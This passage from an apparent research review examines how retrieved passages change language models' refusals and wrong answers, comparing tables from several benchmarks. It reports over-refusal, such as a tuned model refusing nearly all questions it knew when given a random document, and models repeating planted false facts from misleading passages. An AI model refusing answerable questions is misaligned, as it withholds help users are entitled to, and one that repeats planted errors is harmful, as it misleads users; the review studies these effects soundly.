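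For Llama 3 70B, the gain in accuracy was 60% of the fall in refusals. Its truthfulness score therefore rose slightly, but it would have fallen with a penalty of 3 for each wrong answer. The rise of 1.1 points is too small to mean much, because the standard error of the difference is about 3 points with 1,335 questions, treating the two runs as separate samples. GPT-4 Turbo's fall of 12.3 points is about four times the standard error.

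Yang and colleagues attribute the extra wrong answers to irrelevant search results. Their retrieval was crude. They picked five pages at random from the top ten results and joined snippets until they filled a fixed space in the prompt. They estimate that the top five pages contain the answer to about 69% of the questions. For over 30% of questions, the search results included the answer but the prompt had no room for it. But even in the fuller condition, GPT-4 Turbo scored below its closed-book score of 20.0.

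The effect also depended on how well known the subject was. On questions built from a database, Yang and colleagues found that GPT-4 Turbo's truthfulness score was 4 points lower in the fuller condition than closed-book for the most popular subjects. It was 7 points higher for moderately popular subjects and 6 points higher for obscure ones. This makes sense, since a model gains less from a passage about something it already knows.

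There are two reasons for caution about the refusal figures. Yang and colleagues counted empty responses and requests for clarification as refusals, along with "I don't know". They also averaged the results of two automatic graders, one of which was Llama 3 70B itself. But the graders agreed well with people, and grading errors are unlikely to explain why GPT-4 Turbo's wrong answers doubled.

### Following each question from one run to the other

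The totals don't show how GPT-4 Turbo gained its 2.4 points of accuracy, because gains on some questions can cancel out losses on others. An experimenter has to cross-tabulate the two runs to find out, as in this invented example with 100 questions.

| Closed-book outcome | Right with passages | Wrong with passages | Refused with passages | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 26 | 3 | 1 | 30 |
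| Wrong | 4 | 14 | 2 | 20 |
| Refused | 15 | 23 | 12 | 50 |
| Total | 45 | 40 | 15 | 100 |

Accuracy rises from 30% to 45%, but truthfulness falls from 10 to 5 because wrong answers double from 20 to 40. The bottom row of outcomes explains the drop. Passages turned 38 refusals into answers, and only 15 of those answers (39%) were right, which is below the break-even rate of 50%.

Each kind of change has its own effect on the score. With refusals worth nothing, the effects are as follows.

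| Change caused by the passages | Questions | Points if a wrong answer costs 1 | Points if a wrong answer costs 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right to wrong | 3 | −6 | −12 |
| Right to refused | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Wrong to right | 4 | +8 | +16 |
| Wrong to refused | 2 | +2 | +6 |
| Refused to right | 15 | +15 | +15 |
| Refused to wrong | 23 | −23 | −69 |
| Net change | 48 | −5 | −45 |

For the questions the model answered closed-book, the passages helped slightly more than they hurt, adding 3 points at the usual penalty. All of the net damage came from refusals that became answers. If the model had kept refusing those 38 questions, its truthfulness score would have been 13, which is better than in either run. The table suggests keeping the passages and making the model more careful about answering questions it would otherwise refuse, although someone who saw only the totals might remove the passages.

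The same totals could also arise if the model kept all 30 right answers and all 20 wrong ones, and turned its 50 refusals into 15 right answers, 20 wrong answers and 15 refusals. The passages would then have corrected none of its errors, and there would be less reason to retrieve them for questions the model already answers without them.

Keeping the pairs also makes the result more precise. For each question, subtract the closed-book score from the score with passages to get a difference $d_i$. The change in truthfulness is the average of these differences, and its standard error is

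$$\text{SE} = \frac{s_d}{\sqrt{n}},$$

where $s_d$ is the standard deviation of the differences and $n$ is the number of questions. In the invented example this comes to about 8 points, so a fall of 5 could easily be chance. If the same pattern held in a larger test, it would take about 1,060 questions for a 95% interval to exclude zero. An analysis that treated the runs as two unrelated samples would need nearly twice as many.

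### Results for other models

Joren and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro refused less often, but they don't name the dataset beside these figures, which makes the drops hard to interpret. Elsewhere they say that Gemini, when it had no passages, refused 100% of the questions in FreshQA, a dataset about facts that change over time.

Gemini's large drop in refusals on FreshQA was clearly an improvement. Joren and colleagues' figures for sufficient and insufficient passages, when combined, show that Gemini answered about 78% of the questions correctly with passages. It therefore got at most 22% wrong, so its truthfulness score rose from zero to at least 56.

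The other two models' refusal rates are harder to interpret. By the same calculation, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered about 64% of FreshQA correctly with passages and GPT-4o about 79%. Their reported refusal rates with passages are 52% and 31.2%. These can't be rates for the same full set of questions, because correct answers and refusals would then total more than 100% for each model. They must come from other data or from only some of the FreshQA questions, so they are poor evidence of how much refusals fell and a poor basis for comparing the three models.

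Smaller models provide cleaner comparisons. Joren and colleagues tested Mistral 7B with and without passages on MuSiQue and HotpotQA, two sets of questions that often require several facts. Wei and colleagues did the same for Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on four datasets, before applying the training that was their main subject. In the table, the first figure in each cell is closed-book and the second is with passages. Wei and colleagues don't list refusals here, but any response that is neither right nor wrong must be a refusal.

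| Model and dataset | Refused | Right | Wrong | Truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, MuSiQue | 29.8 → 11.8 | 6.6 → 28.8 | 63.6 → 59.4 | −57.0 → −30.6 |
| Mistral 7B, HotpotQA | 7.6 → 9.2 | 32.0 → 46.6 | 60.4 → 44.2 | −28.4 → 2.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, CRAG | 21.3 → 12.6 | 30.6 → 49.0 | 48.1 → 38.4 | −17.4 → 10.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Natural Questions | 12.2 → 8.8 | 27.7 → 50.1 | 60.1 → 41.1 | −32.4 → 9.0 |
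| Qwen2.5-7B, HotpotQA | 14.7 → 12.6 | 24.6 → 43.8 | 60.7 → 43.6 | −36.0 → 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MuSiQue | 15.4 → 25.7 | 7.9 → 11.5 | 76.7 → 62.8 | −68.8 → −51.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, CRAG | 15.4 → 7.7 | 40.1 → 48.8 | 44.5 → 43.5 | −4.4 → 5.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Natural Questions | 6.9 → 4.4 | 43.9 → 44.9 | 49.2 → 50.7 | −5.2 → −5.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, HotpotQA | 12.1 → 6.4 | 34.0 → 44.6 | 53.9 → 49.0 | −19.9 → −4.4 |
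| Llama-3.1-8B, MuSiQue | 24.8 → 14.5 | 10.5 → 12.5 | 64.7 → 73.0 | −54.2 → −60.5 |

Refusals fell in eight of the ten comparisons, and truthfulness rose in six of those eight. Truthfulness also rose in the two comparisons where refusals increased. A fall in refusals is therefore a bad guide to whether the answers became more truthful. The clearest case of harm is Llama-3.1-8B on MuSiQue, where refusals fell by about 10 points and wrong answers account for 8 of those points.

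These small models mostly did better with retrieval, while GPT-4 Turbo did worse. This is likely because, without passages, the small models seldom refused and were often wrong, so retrieval could correct many errors and had few refusals to turn into wrong answers. GPT-4 Turbo refused to answer more than half of the questions and made few errors, so retrieval could more easily make it worse. If that is right, retrieval is riskier for a model that is already good at refusing, at least when the search results are poor. But the datasets and retrieval methods also differ, so this explanation remains a guess.

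None of these experiments compares a frontier model from 2025 or 2026 with and without passages. Kalai and colleagues' tests of Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 separate refusals from wrong answers but don't make that comparison either. Developers' system cards are the obvious place to look for one. A useful result would include all three rates for both runs on the same questions, along with whether the model could run its own searches. Until such results are available for a given model, anyone deploying it would need to run the comparison themselves, because the 2024 figures can't be used to predict how far its refusals will fall or how many of the new answers will be right.

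## When the passages do not contain the answer

When nothing in the collection answers a question, the retrieved passages may contain part of the evidence or none of it, and the model must answer from memory or refuse. Joren and colleagues found that models often give a wrong answer when the passages are insufficient, while Zhou and colleagues found that irrelevant passages make a model refuse questions it can answer. These findings seem to contradict each other, but both can be true, most likely because the passages in the two studies differed in how much they appeared to contain an answer.

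### Wrong answers from insufficient passages

Joren and colleagues used their automatic rater to sort the questions in three datasets by whether the passages were sufficient to answer them. The passages were insufficient for 55.4% of the MuSiQue questions and 22.6% of those in FreshQA, where people had picked the source pages by hand. In the prompt, the researchers told the models to answer "using only the provided search results" and warned that some results might be irrelevant, but didn't mention refusing. The table gives accuracy in percent, first with sufficient passages and then with insufficient ones.

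| Model | FreshQA | MuSiQue | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 89.1 → 41.2 | 83.4 → 49.5 | 67.5 → 49.4 |
| GPT-4o | 89.1 → 44.1 | 83.4 → 61.4 | 71.9 → 59.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 73.1 → 33.3 | 74.0 → 40.4 | 66.7 → 38.3 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 27.5 → 6.9 | 23.3 → 10.1 | 64.1 → 37.9 |

The 35–62% range describes the three large models, although Claude's result on FreshQA falls just below it. Joren and colleagues report that when the models didn't answer correctly, they tended to give a wrong answer rather than refuse, especially on multi-hop questions. Claude refused more often than Gemini and GPT-4o did, and it answered fewer questions correctly.

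In the most striking case, Gemma's wrong answers rose from 10.2% with no passages to 66.1% with insufficient ones, according to Rashtchian and Juan. Some of that rise may come from the choice of questions. The paper's breakdowns compare closed-book results on all the questions with results on only those for which the search didn't find enough information, and the second group is probably harder. A fair comparison would use the same questions in both runs.

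One of Joren and colleagues' own tests also goes against the headline finding that models answer wrongly instead of refusing. People labelled 115 questions and judged the passages insufficient for 52 of them. Refusal was the most common response to those 52 from all five models tested, with rates from 50.0% for Gemini 1.5 Pro to 73.1% for the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash. Wrong answers were still frequent, at 15.4% for GPT-4o and 40.4% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. The set is small, so each rate could be off by more than ten points, but the results suggest that the headline finding holds for some kinds of question and not in general.

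### How models can be right without enough evidence

Joren and colleagues identified eight types of cases where the model answered correctly even though the rater had judged the passages insufficient. These correct answers matter because they determine how many refusals one should want.

A model can answer three types of question correctly by luck. A yes/no question gives it a 50% chance, and a question such as which of two bands has more members is not much harder. The model can also guess correctly on an ambiguous question if it happens to pick the reading used in the answer key.

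In three other types, the passages helped but did not fully answer the question. In the first, they contain fragments from which the model can infer the rest. For example, one question asks which series *Mickey's Safari in Letterland* belongs to, and the passages say only that it is a video game and that Walt Disney voiced Mickey Mouse. In the second, the passages supply one fact and the model has to recall another, as when they list a film's actresses and the model must recall which of them appeared in a certain sitcom. The third type requires a long chain of cross-referencing, such as matching lists of cycling races against lists of winners year by year.

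The remaining types are rater or grader errors, and questions the model could already answer closed-book. Joren and colleagues don't give counts for the eight types, so it is hard to test their view that prior knowledge explains most of the correct answers. They do report that when they removed the questions the model could answer closed-book, models still got many of the others right.

A rough check suggests that rater error can't account for much. On the hand-labelled set, the rater's precision and recall were equal, so its eight errors split evenly, with four sufficient cases marked insufficient. Those four are about 8% of the cases it called insufficient, far below 35–62%. Prior knowledge also doesn't seem to explain all the correct answers. GPT-4o answered 48.0% of HotpotQA questions correctly without passages, but 59.5% of those with insufficient passages. The two groups of questions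 differ, so the gap isn't proof, but we would expect it if partial evidence, or a greater readiness to guess, adds some right answers.

Much newer models show the same pattern. *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) reports that search agents built on Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 correctly answered 37–39% of questions designed to be unanswerable from the collection, without seeing a supporting passage.

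Refusing whenever the passages fall short would therefore lose many correct answers. But the types do not all deserve equal credit. A random guess on a yes/no question only breaks even on average if the penalty for a wrong answer equals the reward for a right one, and it loses points if the penalty is higher. Combining a remembered fact with a retrieved one, as in the tramway example, deserves more credit.

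### Ten irrelevant passages

Zhou and colleagues removed the partial evidence. They asked simple factual questions that one document can answer, and gave the model ten passages that did not contain the answer. They chose these passages with a search that scored both wording and meaning, so that the passages would seem relevant, like the wrong ones a real retriever returns. In other runs they supplied no passages, or one helpful passage among nine irrelevant ones.

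Their main results are for Qwen-2.5-7B, tested on questions in Chinese. The published rates are consistent with a test of 300 questions, 152 of which counted as known under the sampling rule described earlier. The number of responses in each class can be calculated from those rates.

| Questions and response | No passages | Ten irrelevant | One helpful, nine irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known (152): right | 119 | 22 | 150 |
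| Known: refused | 0 | 54 | 0 |
| Known: wrong | 33 | 76 | 2 |
| Not known (148): right | 1 | 10 | 109 |
| Not known: refused | 8 | 55 | 0 |
| Not known: wrong | 139 | 83 | 39 |

With ten irrelevant passages, only about half of the refusals (55 of 109) were correct. The other 54 were the over-refusals mentioned earlier, which made up 35.5% of the known questions.

The irrelevant passages had both of the effects that the two findings describe, making Qwen refuse questions it knew the answers to and give wrong answers to questions it had been getting right. Of the 97 right answers it lost on known questions, 54 correspond to new refusals and 43 to additional wrong answers. Accuracy over the whole test fell from 40% to 10.7%, and the truthfulness score fell from about −17 to about −42.

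Zhou and colleagues grouped questions into four classes by how well the model knew the answer, and found that refusals increased in all four, including for highly known questions. The share of attempted answers that were right fell for highly known and maybe known questions, but rose for weakly known and unknown ones. Even so, the model answered only ten of the 148 unknown questions correctly. The passages may have suggested candidates of the right kind, or the model may have guessed luckily.

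One helpful passage reversed nearly all of this, bringing accuracy to 86.3%. Adding more helpful passages brought little further gain, and adding more irrelevant ones did little harm. The model can evidently find the useful passage among similar but unhelpful ones. However, it still never refused to answer, and it gave 41 wrong answers.

### Passages from the wrong subject

An irrelevant passage may be about the right subject, like the one about the Ostrey library's architect, or about something else. Comparing these two kinds of passage helps explain the results above.

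Wen, Howe and Wang (2024), in *Characterizing LLM Abstention Behavior in Science QA with Context Perturbations*, tested six models on one general dataset (SQuAD2) and three scientific ones. They asked each question with its proper passage, with no passage, with a passage from another question chosen at random, and with the proper passage plus a random one. The prompt told the models to answer "Unanswerable" when unsure. The table gives GPT-4o's refusal rates, in percent, for questions that the proper passage answers.

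| Dataset | Proper passage | No passage | Random passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD2 (general) | 5.1 | 40.0 | 100.0 |
| PubMedQA (medicine) | 30.1 | 91.7 | 100.0 |
| QASPER (computer science papers) | 41.1 | 97.5 | 94.3 |
| BioASQ (medicine) | 0.0 | 45.7 | 0.0 |

On SQuAD2, all six models refused more often with a random passage than with no passage. The increase was large for every model except Flan-T5, which already refused nearly everything. On QASPER, however, five of the six models refused answerable questions slightly less often with a random passage than with none, so the results don't quite support Wen and colleagues' conclusion that random text consistently helps models refuse. Many of those questions refer to "they" or "this study" and make little sense without the paper, so the models had good reason to refuse them with or without a random passage.

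BioASQ, a set of yes/no questions, was the exception. No model refused any of its questions when given a random passage. The models leaned towards answering "no", and GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 64 points. The instruction to answer only "Yes" or "No" probably contributes, since Flan-T5 and Llama 2 became much better at refusing yes/no questions when Wen and colleagues removed it. The yes/no format can't be the whole explanation, because random passages made the models refuse nearly all of PubMedQA's questions, which take yes, no or maybe.

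Adding a random passage to the proper one usually made little difference, much as in the experiment with nine irrelevant passages. GPT-4o's refusals on answerable SQuAD2 questions didn't change, but Llama 2's rose by 22.8 points.

Wen and colleagues treat refusal as the ideal response when the passage is missing or random, though they grant that a model may know the answer. In an error analysis of BioASQ questions that GPT-3.5 answered without a passage instead of refusing, about 90% of the sampled answers were correct. The combined standard described earlier would not count these correct answers as failures.

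*How Retrieved Context Shapes Internal Representations in RAG* (Yeh and Li, 2026) comes closest to replicating both findings. Yeh and Li retrieved documents from a very large collection and had GPT-5 pick out relevant documents and "distracting" ones, which were related to the question but didn't help answer it. They took random documents from searches for other questions. Each prompt contained one document. They classed questions as easy if the model had answered them correctly closed-book, and hard if it hadn't.

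The table shows their results for Gemma 3 27B on TriviaQA, as the percentages of questions it answered correctly, answered wrongly and refused to answer. The base model has learned only to continue text. The instruction-tuned version has had further training to follow requests, and is the kind people normally use.

| Version and document | Easy: right / wrong / refused | Hard: right / wrong / refused |
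|---|---|---|
| Base, relevant | 92.4 / 4.2 / 3.4 | 52.5 / 35.6 / 11.9 |
| Base, distracting | 79.5 / 15.8 / 4.7 | 14.8 / 72.4 / 12.8 |
| Base, random | 89.4 / 6.8 / 3.8 | 15.6 / 65.4 / 19.0 |
| Tuned, relevant | 90.4 / 6.5 / 3.1 | 65.2 / 27.8 / 7.0 |
| Tuned, distracting | 8.5 / 29.7 / 61.8 | 0.7 / 25.1 / 74.2 |
| Tuned, random | 1.7 / 0.7 / 97.6 | 0.0 / 1.9 / 98.1 |

When the prompt contained a random document, the tuned model refused 97.6% of the questions it had answered correctly without one, compared with an over-refusal rate of 35.5% for Qwen. With a distracting document on the right subject, the tuned model refused less, but gave wrong answers to 29.7% of the easy questions and 25.1% of the hard ones. Nearly all of the extra answers to hard questions were wrong.

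Pan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?*, measure how well a model picks the questions it refuses. Their Refusal Index is the rank correlation between a model's probability of refusing a question and its probability of getting it wrong. A high value means the model tends to refuse the questions it would get wrong, however many it refuses overall. To estimate the index, they run the test once with refusals allowed, then make the model answer the questions it refused. Across 16 models, they report that refusals tracked errors less well when the supplied text lacked the true answer. Their test of noisy text includes inconsistent passages as well as unhelpful ones, so it doesn't isolate the effect of missing evidence. It does support the view that passages change which questions a model refuses, not only how many.

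### Which differences matter

Several differences between the experiments might explain why one found too few refusals and another too many. The evidence is strongest for the difference in the kind of passage.

**Partial or absent evidence.** In the comparisons above, the insufficient passages in Joren and colleagues' datasets often contained some of the facts, while a random passage contains none. Yeh and Li varied the document while keeping the model and dataset fixed, and found the expected difference. Wen and colleagues tested this further with SQuAD2's unanswerable questions, which come with a paragraph on the right subject. One question is who moved to Hollywood in 2004, and its paragraph mentions a move to Holyrood that year. GPT-3.5 refused 53.3% of these questions with the on-topic paragraph and 99.2% with a random one. All six models refused less often with the on-topic paragraph.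 However, these experiments compare on-topic text with random text, not passages containing one of two needed facts with passages containing neither. In CLADE, passages naming only the broad family of diseases produced many errors, which fits the pattern, but each kind of passage was tested with different questions.

How often a model refuses closed-book must limit how far passages can lower its refusal rate. Qwen refused only 2.7% of questions closed-book, so its rate could hardly fall, whereas Claude 3.5 Sonnet started at 84.1%. But the starting rate doesn't explain whether refusals rise or fall, since random passages raised GPT-4o's refusals on PubMedQA from 91.7% to 100%. Zhou and colleagues also tested a version of Qwen fine-tuned to refuse, and its refusals rose from 19.0% closed-book to 71.7% with ten irrelevant passages. The fine-tuning may have changed more than the starting rate,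 though, so how much that rate matters by itself is still an inference.

A model told to use only the retrieved passages should refuse more often when they are irrelevant. Joren and colleagues gave this instruction in their main prompt, but their models still answered often, so it can't explain why they refused so little. The prompt also didn't invite the models to refuse, which might explain it. In separate runs with Mistral, the prompts did include "I don't know", both with and without passages, and refusals fell on MuSiQue but rose slightly on HotpotQA.

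Wording could also change how to interpret the over-refusals. If the prompt says to answer from the document, a model that refuses when given a random document is following the instruction, even if it could answer without the document. Instruction tuning would then produce the difference that Yeh and Li observed between base and tuned models. Wen and colleagues' yes/no test shows that wording can matter a great deal, but it is still a guess that wording explains the gap between the two main findings. An easy way to test this would be to give models the same irrelevant passages under both instructions.

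Zhou and colleagues used single-hop questions, which need one fact. Joren and colleagues found the problem of wrong answers worst on multi-hop questions, which need several. But a retriever is also more likely to find only some of the needed facts when a question is multi-hop. The number of hops and the presence of partial evidence therefore vary together, and the published results don't separate their effects.

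**Model size** doesn't explain the difference between Qwen, which is small, and the large models in Joren and colleagues' headline result. Gemma 2 27B often answered wrongly with insufficient passages, while the tuned Gemma 3 27B, which is the same size, refused nearly everything with random ones. Large models can also refuse too much when the passages do contain the answer. *LIT-RAGBench* (2026), which tested models in Japanese and English, found this in 25.9% of cases for Claude Sonnet 4 and 21.3% for the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B.

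A test set built with random passages will misrepresent how a working system behaves. The model will refuse often and give few wrong answers on it. When a real retriever misses the answer, it returns related passages, which are likely to produce more wrong answers.

### Why passages might have these effects

Random passages mostly make models refuse, which counts against Joren and colleagues' suggestion that the mere presence of text raises a model's confidence. A narrower version fits better, in which the model takes a passage on the same subject as the question as a sign that the question is answerable. The architect passage, for example, names the Ostrey library and describes its building, so it seems likely to give the year as well.

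On-topic passages seem to make models answer more often than random text does, but not always more often than no text at all. When Wen and colleagues removed the on-topic paragraphs from SQuAD2's unanswerable questions, four of the six models refused less often. For those models, the paragraphs had helped to reveal that the questions had no answer.

The over-refusals need a second mechanism, because a model that knows the date could ignore the passage about the architect. The base version of Gemma 3 kept 89.4% of its easy answers when given a random document, while the tuned version kept 1.7%. The tuned model probably still has the knowledge but stops using it when given a document. If so, the two findings share a cause. The tuned model would be relying too much on the passages, and too little on what it knows, to judge whether a question is answerable. It would then answer when the passages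 look promising and refuse when they don't.

Researchers have looked inside models for what causes refusals, but they mostly haven't tested this idea. As a model reads a prompt, each layer produces hidden states, which are lists of numbers that later layers use. *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) found directions in these states that show whether the model recognises an entity, such as an athlete or a film. Changing the hidden states along these directions made the model refuse questions about entities it knew, or invent facts about ones it didn't. This is causal evidence about what a model can recall, not about how it handles retrieved text. A passage that repeats the library's name might trigger the same recognition, but this is speculation.

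Other work has looked in models' hidden states for signs that a question is unanswerable, since a model may carry such a signal and still fail to act on it. *The Curious Case of Hallucinatory (Un)answerability* (2023) trained a simple classifier on 400 answerable and 400 unanswerable examples to predict answerability from a model's last hidden layer. *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions* (2025) subtracts the average hidden state for answerable pairs of passage and question from the average for unanswerable pairs, and tests the difference as a direction that could indicate unanswerability.

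Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, asked why models fail to act on it. For each prompt they compared the model's scores for the first token of its reply:

$$\Delta = z_{\text{answer}} - z_{\text{refuse}},$$

where $z_{\text{answer}}$ is the highest score of any token that begins an answer, and $z_{\text{refuse}}$ the highest of any that begins a refusal. The model leans towards answering when $\Delta$ is zero or more. Its sign matched what the model went on to do in 97.6% of cases.

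Across ten models of 3 to 14 billion parameters, $\Delta$ was usually higher for answerable questions than for unanswerable ones, so the models contained some information about whether a question was answerable. But $\Delta$ still favoured answering on 27% of the unanswerable questions. Nguyen and colleagues then searched each network for the components that affected $\Delta$, which were typically about 5% of those they examined. The components that push towards answering tend to be in earlier layers than those that push towards refusing, which are often too weak to reverse the decision.

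Strengthening the refusal components cut the rate of answers to unanswerable questions from 29.6% to 19.7%, but raised wrongful refusals of answerable questions from 32.0% to 41.5%. Removing the components that supposedly promote answering made models answer more often. Nguyen and colleagues explain that these components also help to separate answerable questions from unanswerable ones. This is plausible, but it means that "early push, late correction" is too simple a description.

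Two of their three datasets supply passages. SQuAD2 pairs its unanswerable questions with on-topic paragraphs, and their version of MuSiQue leaves out a document needed for the answer. The work therefore covers missing evidence, though with prepared passages rather than live search. It doesn't compare the same question with and without passages, so it helps explain why a model answers from inadequate text but not why adding text changes its decision.

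Yeh and Li recorded the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, just before the model begins its reply, and measured how far it moved when they added a retrieved document. Relevant documents moved it little, while random ones moved it most. The further it moved, the more likely the model was to refuse. In the base models, the shift from random documents largely disappeared, and so did most of the refusals. When the prompt held several documents, a single relevant one kept the state near its usual position. This fits the recovery that Zhou and colleagues saw when they put one helpful passage among nine irrelevant ones.

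This is the most direct evidence on how retrieved text leads to refusals, but it is a correlation. The shift might cause the refusal, or it might reflect whatever already determined it elsewhere in the network. Yeh and Li interpret the shift as the model recognising that the document is useless. That may be right, but it doesn't explain why the model refuses easy questions instead of answering them from memory.

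## When the passages support a wrong answer

The passage that wrongly dates the Ostrey library to 1921 counts as sufficient context, so a model told to refuse when information is lacking has no reason to refuse. The model does have a reason to refuse when it is given the passage about the architect, which doesn't include a date.

### The same questions with missing and misleading passages

Setiawan built a benchmark, GRAB-RAG, to measure how much this difference matters. It has 500 questions from Natural Questions and 500 from HotpotQA, none of them yes/no questions. Setiawan ran them on three small models without training them further: Phi-4-mini (3.8 billion parameters), Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Each prompt contained five passages, in one of four combinations:

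- **Supportive:** all five places hold passages that support the right answer, with repeats, since each question has only one or two such passages.
- **Degraded:** three places hold supporting passages, and two hold irrelevant ones that the retriever ranked highly.
- **Missing:** all five passages are irrelevant.
- **Misleading:** one supporting passage has a plausible wrong answer in place of the right one, and the other four passages are irrelevant.

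The comparison uses only the 202 Natural Questions items and 330 HotpotQA items for which a clean substitution was possible. The table gives the percentage of questions the models answered when prompted to refuse if the passages didn't contain enough information.

| Model | Natural Questions: missing → misleading | HotpotQA: missing → misleading |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 1.0 → 43.1 | 0.0 → 13.6 |
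| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.0 → 74.3 | 0.9 → 27.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.0 → 71.3 | 0.0 → 19.4 |

When given a misleading passage, the models answered 41.6% of the questions on average (63% on Natural Questions and 20% on HotpotQA), but no model answered more than 1% when the evidence was missing. Setiawan also tried four other ways of deciding whether to refuse, and the misleading passage produced more answers than missing evidence in all 30 combinations of model, dataset and method. The result doesn't seem to depend on which wrong answers the program picked. When Setiawan repeated the test for Llama on Natural Questions with a new random selection, no rate changed by more than 2.3 percentage points.

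The models refused nearly every question with missing evidence, probably partly because the reply format made them choose between "answer" and "abstain" every time. Even when the prompt gave no advice about refusing, Llama and Qwen answered fewer than 4% of these questions. An ordinary chat prompt might well produce more answers.

### What the models answered

Across all five methods, the models gave 2,350 answers to questions with a misleading passage. Of these, 59.6% repeated the planted error, 4.3% were right and 36.2% were wrong in some other way. With the refusal instruction alone, 63% repeated the error and 3% were right. The share of right answers may be slightly too low, because a reply counted as right only if it matched the reference answer, but counted as a repeat if it contained the planted error anywhere.

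Setiawan concludes that the misleading passage overwrites correct answers the models could otherwise give, noting that they got 53–73% of the same questions right with supportive passages. But that figure measures how well the models read a passage, not what they already knew. Without any passage, they answered only 12% of these questions correctly, so they had no correct answer to overwrite for most questions.

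Llama on Natural Questions is a better test of overwriting, because it answered about 66 of the 202 questions correctly closed-book. With the misleading passage and the refusal instruction, it gave only three right answers and refused 52 questions. Even if it had answered all 52 correctly closed-book, at least 11 right answers must have become wrong ones. But the prompt told the model to use only the passages, so it was partly following instructions.

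### Why the effect is smaller on HotpotQA

HotpotQA questions usually require linking facts from two passages. Setiawan suggests that changing one of the facts often breaks the link, and that the models detect the inconsistency. A Natural Questions passage about a cricket final, by contrast, still makes sense when the winner is changed to another country. *Task Matters* (2025) offers some support for this explanation, since it found that models rely more on their own knowledge when a passage is less plausible. With the refusal instruction, about 5% of the answers were right on HotpotQA, compared with 2% on Natural Questions.

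Clumsy substitutions don't explain the gap. Setiawan checked 200 altered passages by hand and judged 10% of those for Natural Questions and 16% of those for HotpotQA to be plainly broken. On the passages that passed, the models still answered 66% of the questions from Natural Questions and 21% of those from HotpotQA.

A simpler explanation is that many of the refusals may be ordinary refusals for missing evidence. Each HotpotQA question has two supporting passages, but the misleading prompt contains only the altered one, along with four passages from outside the supporting set. When both supporting passages were present and intact, the models answered about the same share of HotpotQA questions (80%) as Natural Questions ones (79%). Restoring the second passage to the misleading prompt would show which explanation is right.

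Natural Questions lacks a similar control. The supporting passage appears three times in the degraded condition, but the altered passage appears only once in the misleading condition. Some models may have refused because they missed a single mention of an answer, rather than because they detected that it was false. A prompt with one intact passage among four irrelevant ones would help distinguish these two explanations.

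### How far the result extends

The questions that allowed a clean substitution were easier than the rest. With supportive passages, accuracy on them was 22.6 points higher on Natural Questions and 10.7 points higher on HotpotQA. Setiawan argues that this makes the result conservative, but that isn't obvious, because a short, clear answer is easy to replace and also easy for a model to find and repeat. The comparison between missing and misleading evidence still holds, because both conditions use the same questions, but the 41.6% rate may not apply to questions in general. It may also not apply to every search, because the test placed one false passage among four irrelevant ones, and a real search might return the same error several times or return it alongside the truth.

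GRAB-RAG counts even a correct answer to a misleading prompt as a failure, which is its most debatable choice. Readers can't check such an answer against the passages, and it might be correct only by luck, but the rule gives a model that spots and corrects the error the same score as one that repeats it.

Counting right answers as failures makes little difference for these three models, because leaving them out lowers the failure rate only from 41.6% to about 40%. It would matter much more for a model that could answer more of the questions correctly from memory. A model that ignored every planted error and answered every question correctly would fail 100% of the time, the same as a model that repeated every error. Tests of stronger models on this benchmark should therefore report right answers separately.

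In *MemToC* (Varlamov, Zinnatullin and colleagues, 2026), two annotators from the research team chose the best response in 100 cases where a model's memory conflicted with an outside source. They generally preferred a reply that mentioned the disagreement to one that gave the right answer without mentioning it. When both the memory and the source were wrong, they preferred a statement of uncertainty to an unexplained refusal.

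### When the model's memory and the passage conflict

*Memory vs. Context?* (2026) gives the usual names for these conflicts. A context-memory conflict is between the supplied text and what the model learned in training, and an inter-context conflict is between passages. Researchers studied both for years before they started counting refusals.

In early experiments that replaced a name in a passage, models often kept to what they remembered. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, suspected that the edits were too crude. If "London" replaces "Washington D.C." in a sentence about the American capital and the Washington Monument, the rest of the sentence still points to Washington. They used coherent contrary passages and let models choose between their closed-book answer, the contrary answer and "Uncertain". Given only two contrary passages, GPT-4 kept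 its closed-book answer in just 8.9% of the cases where it chose one of the two answers. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) likewise attributes the difference between the older and newer results to the quality of the evidence.

This percentage measures how stubbornly models keep their original answers, not how truthful they are. Xie and colleagues included questions that the models had answered wrongly without passages, so following the contrary passage was sometimes right. The percentage also leaves out "Uncertain" responses.

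Varlamov and colleagues avoid both problems by checking whether the model's memory and the outside source are each correct, and by counting refusals. They use 542 factual questions, and their outside source is the output of a software tool, such as a lookup. The table compares four small instruction-tuned models with one larger model.

| Situation and response | Four models, 7–9B | Llama-3.3-70B |
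|---|---|---|
| Memory right, tool wrong: keeps the right answer | 6.5–17.1% | 21% |
| Memory wrong, tool right: follows the tool | 86.0–93.1% | 96% |
| Both wrong: repeats the tool's error | 78.4–86.0% | 85% |
| Tool reports a failure: refuses | 73.9–99.5% | 44% |

The small models show much the same contrast as in GRAB-RAG. They usually refuse when the source has visibly failed, but usually repeat its error when the source looks normal. Annotators found no mention of the disagreement in 120 responses that gave the tool's wrong answer.

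When nine passages in ten are right and the model's own answer is right one time in eight, as in GRAB-RAG, following the passage is the better policy, and a test with a false passage shows only the errors that policy causes. Following the passage is a failure when the model abandons an answer it has good reason to trust. Even the 6.5–17.1% may not measure that failure exactly, because Varlamov and colleagues made the models guess when unsure, so some of the right answers the models gave up were probably lucky guesses.

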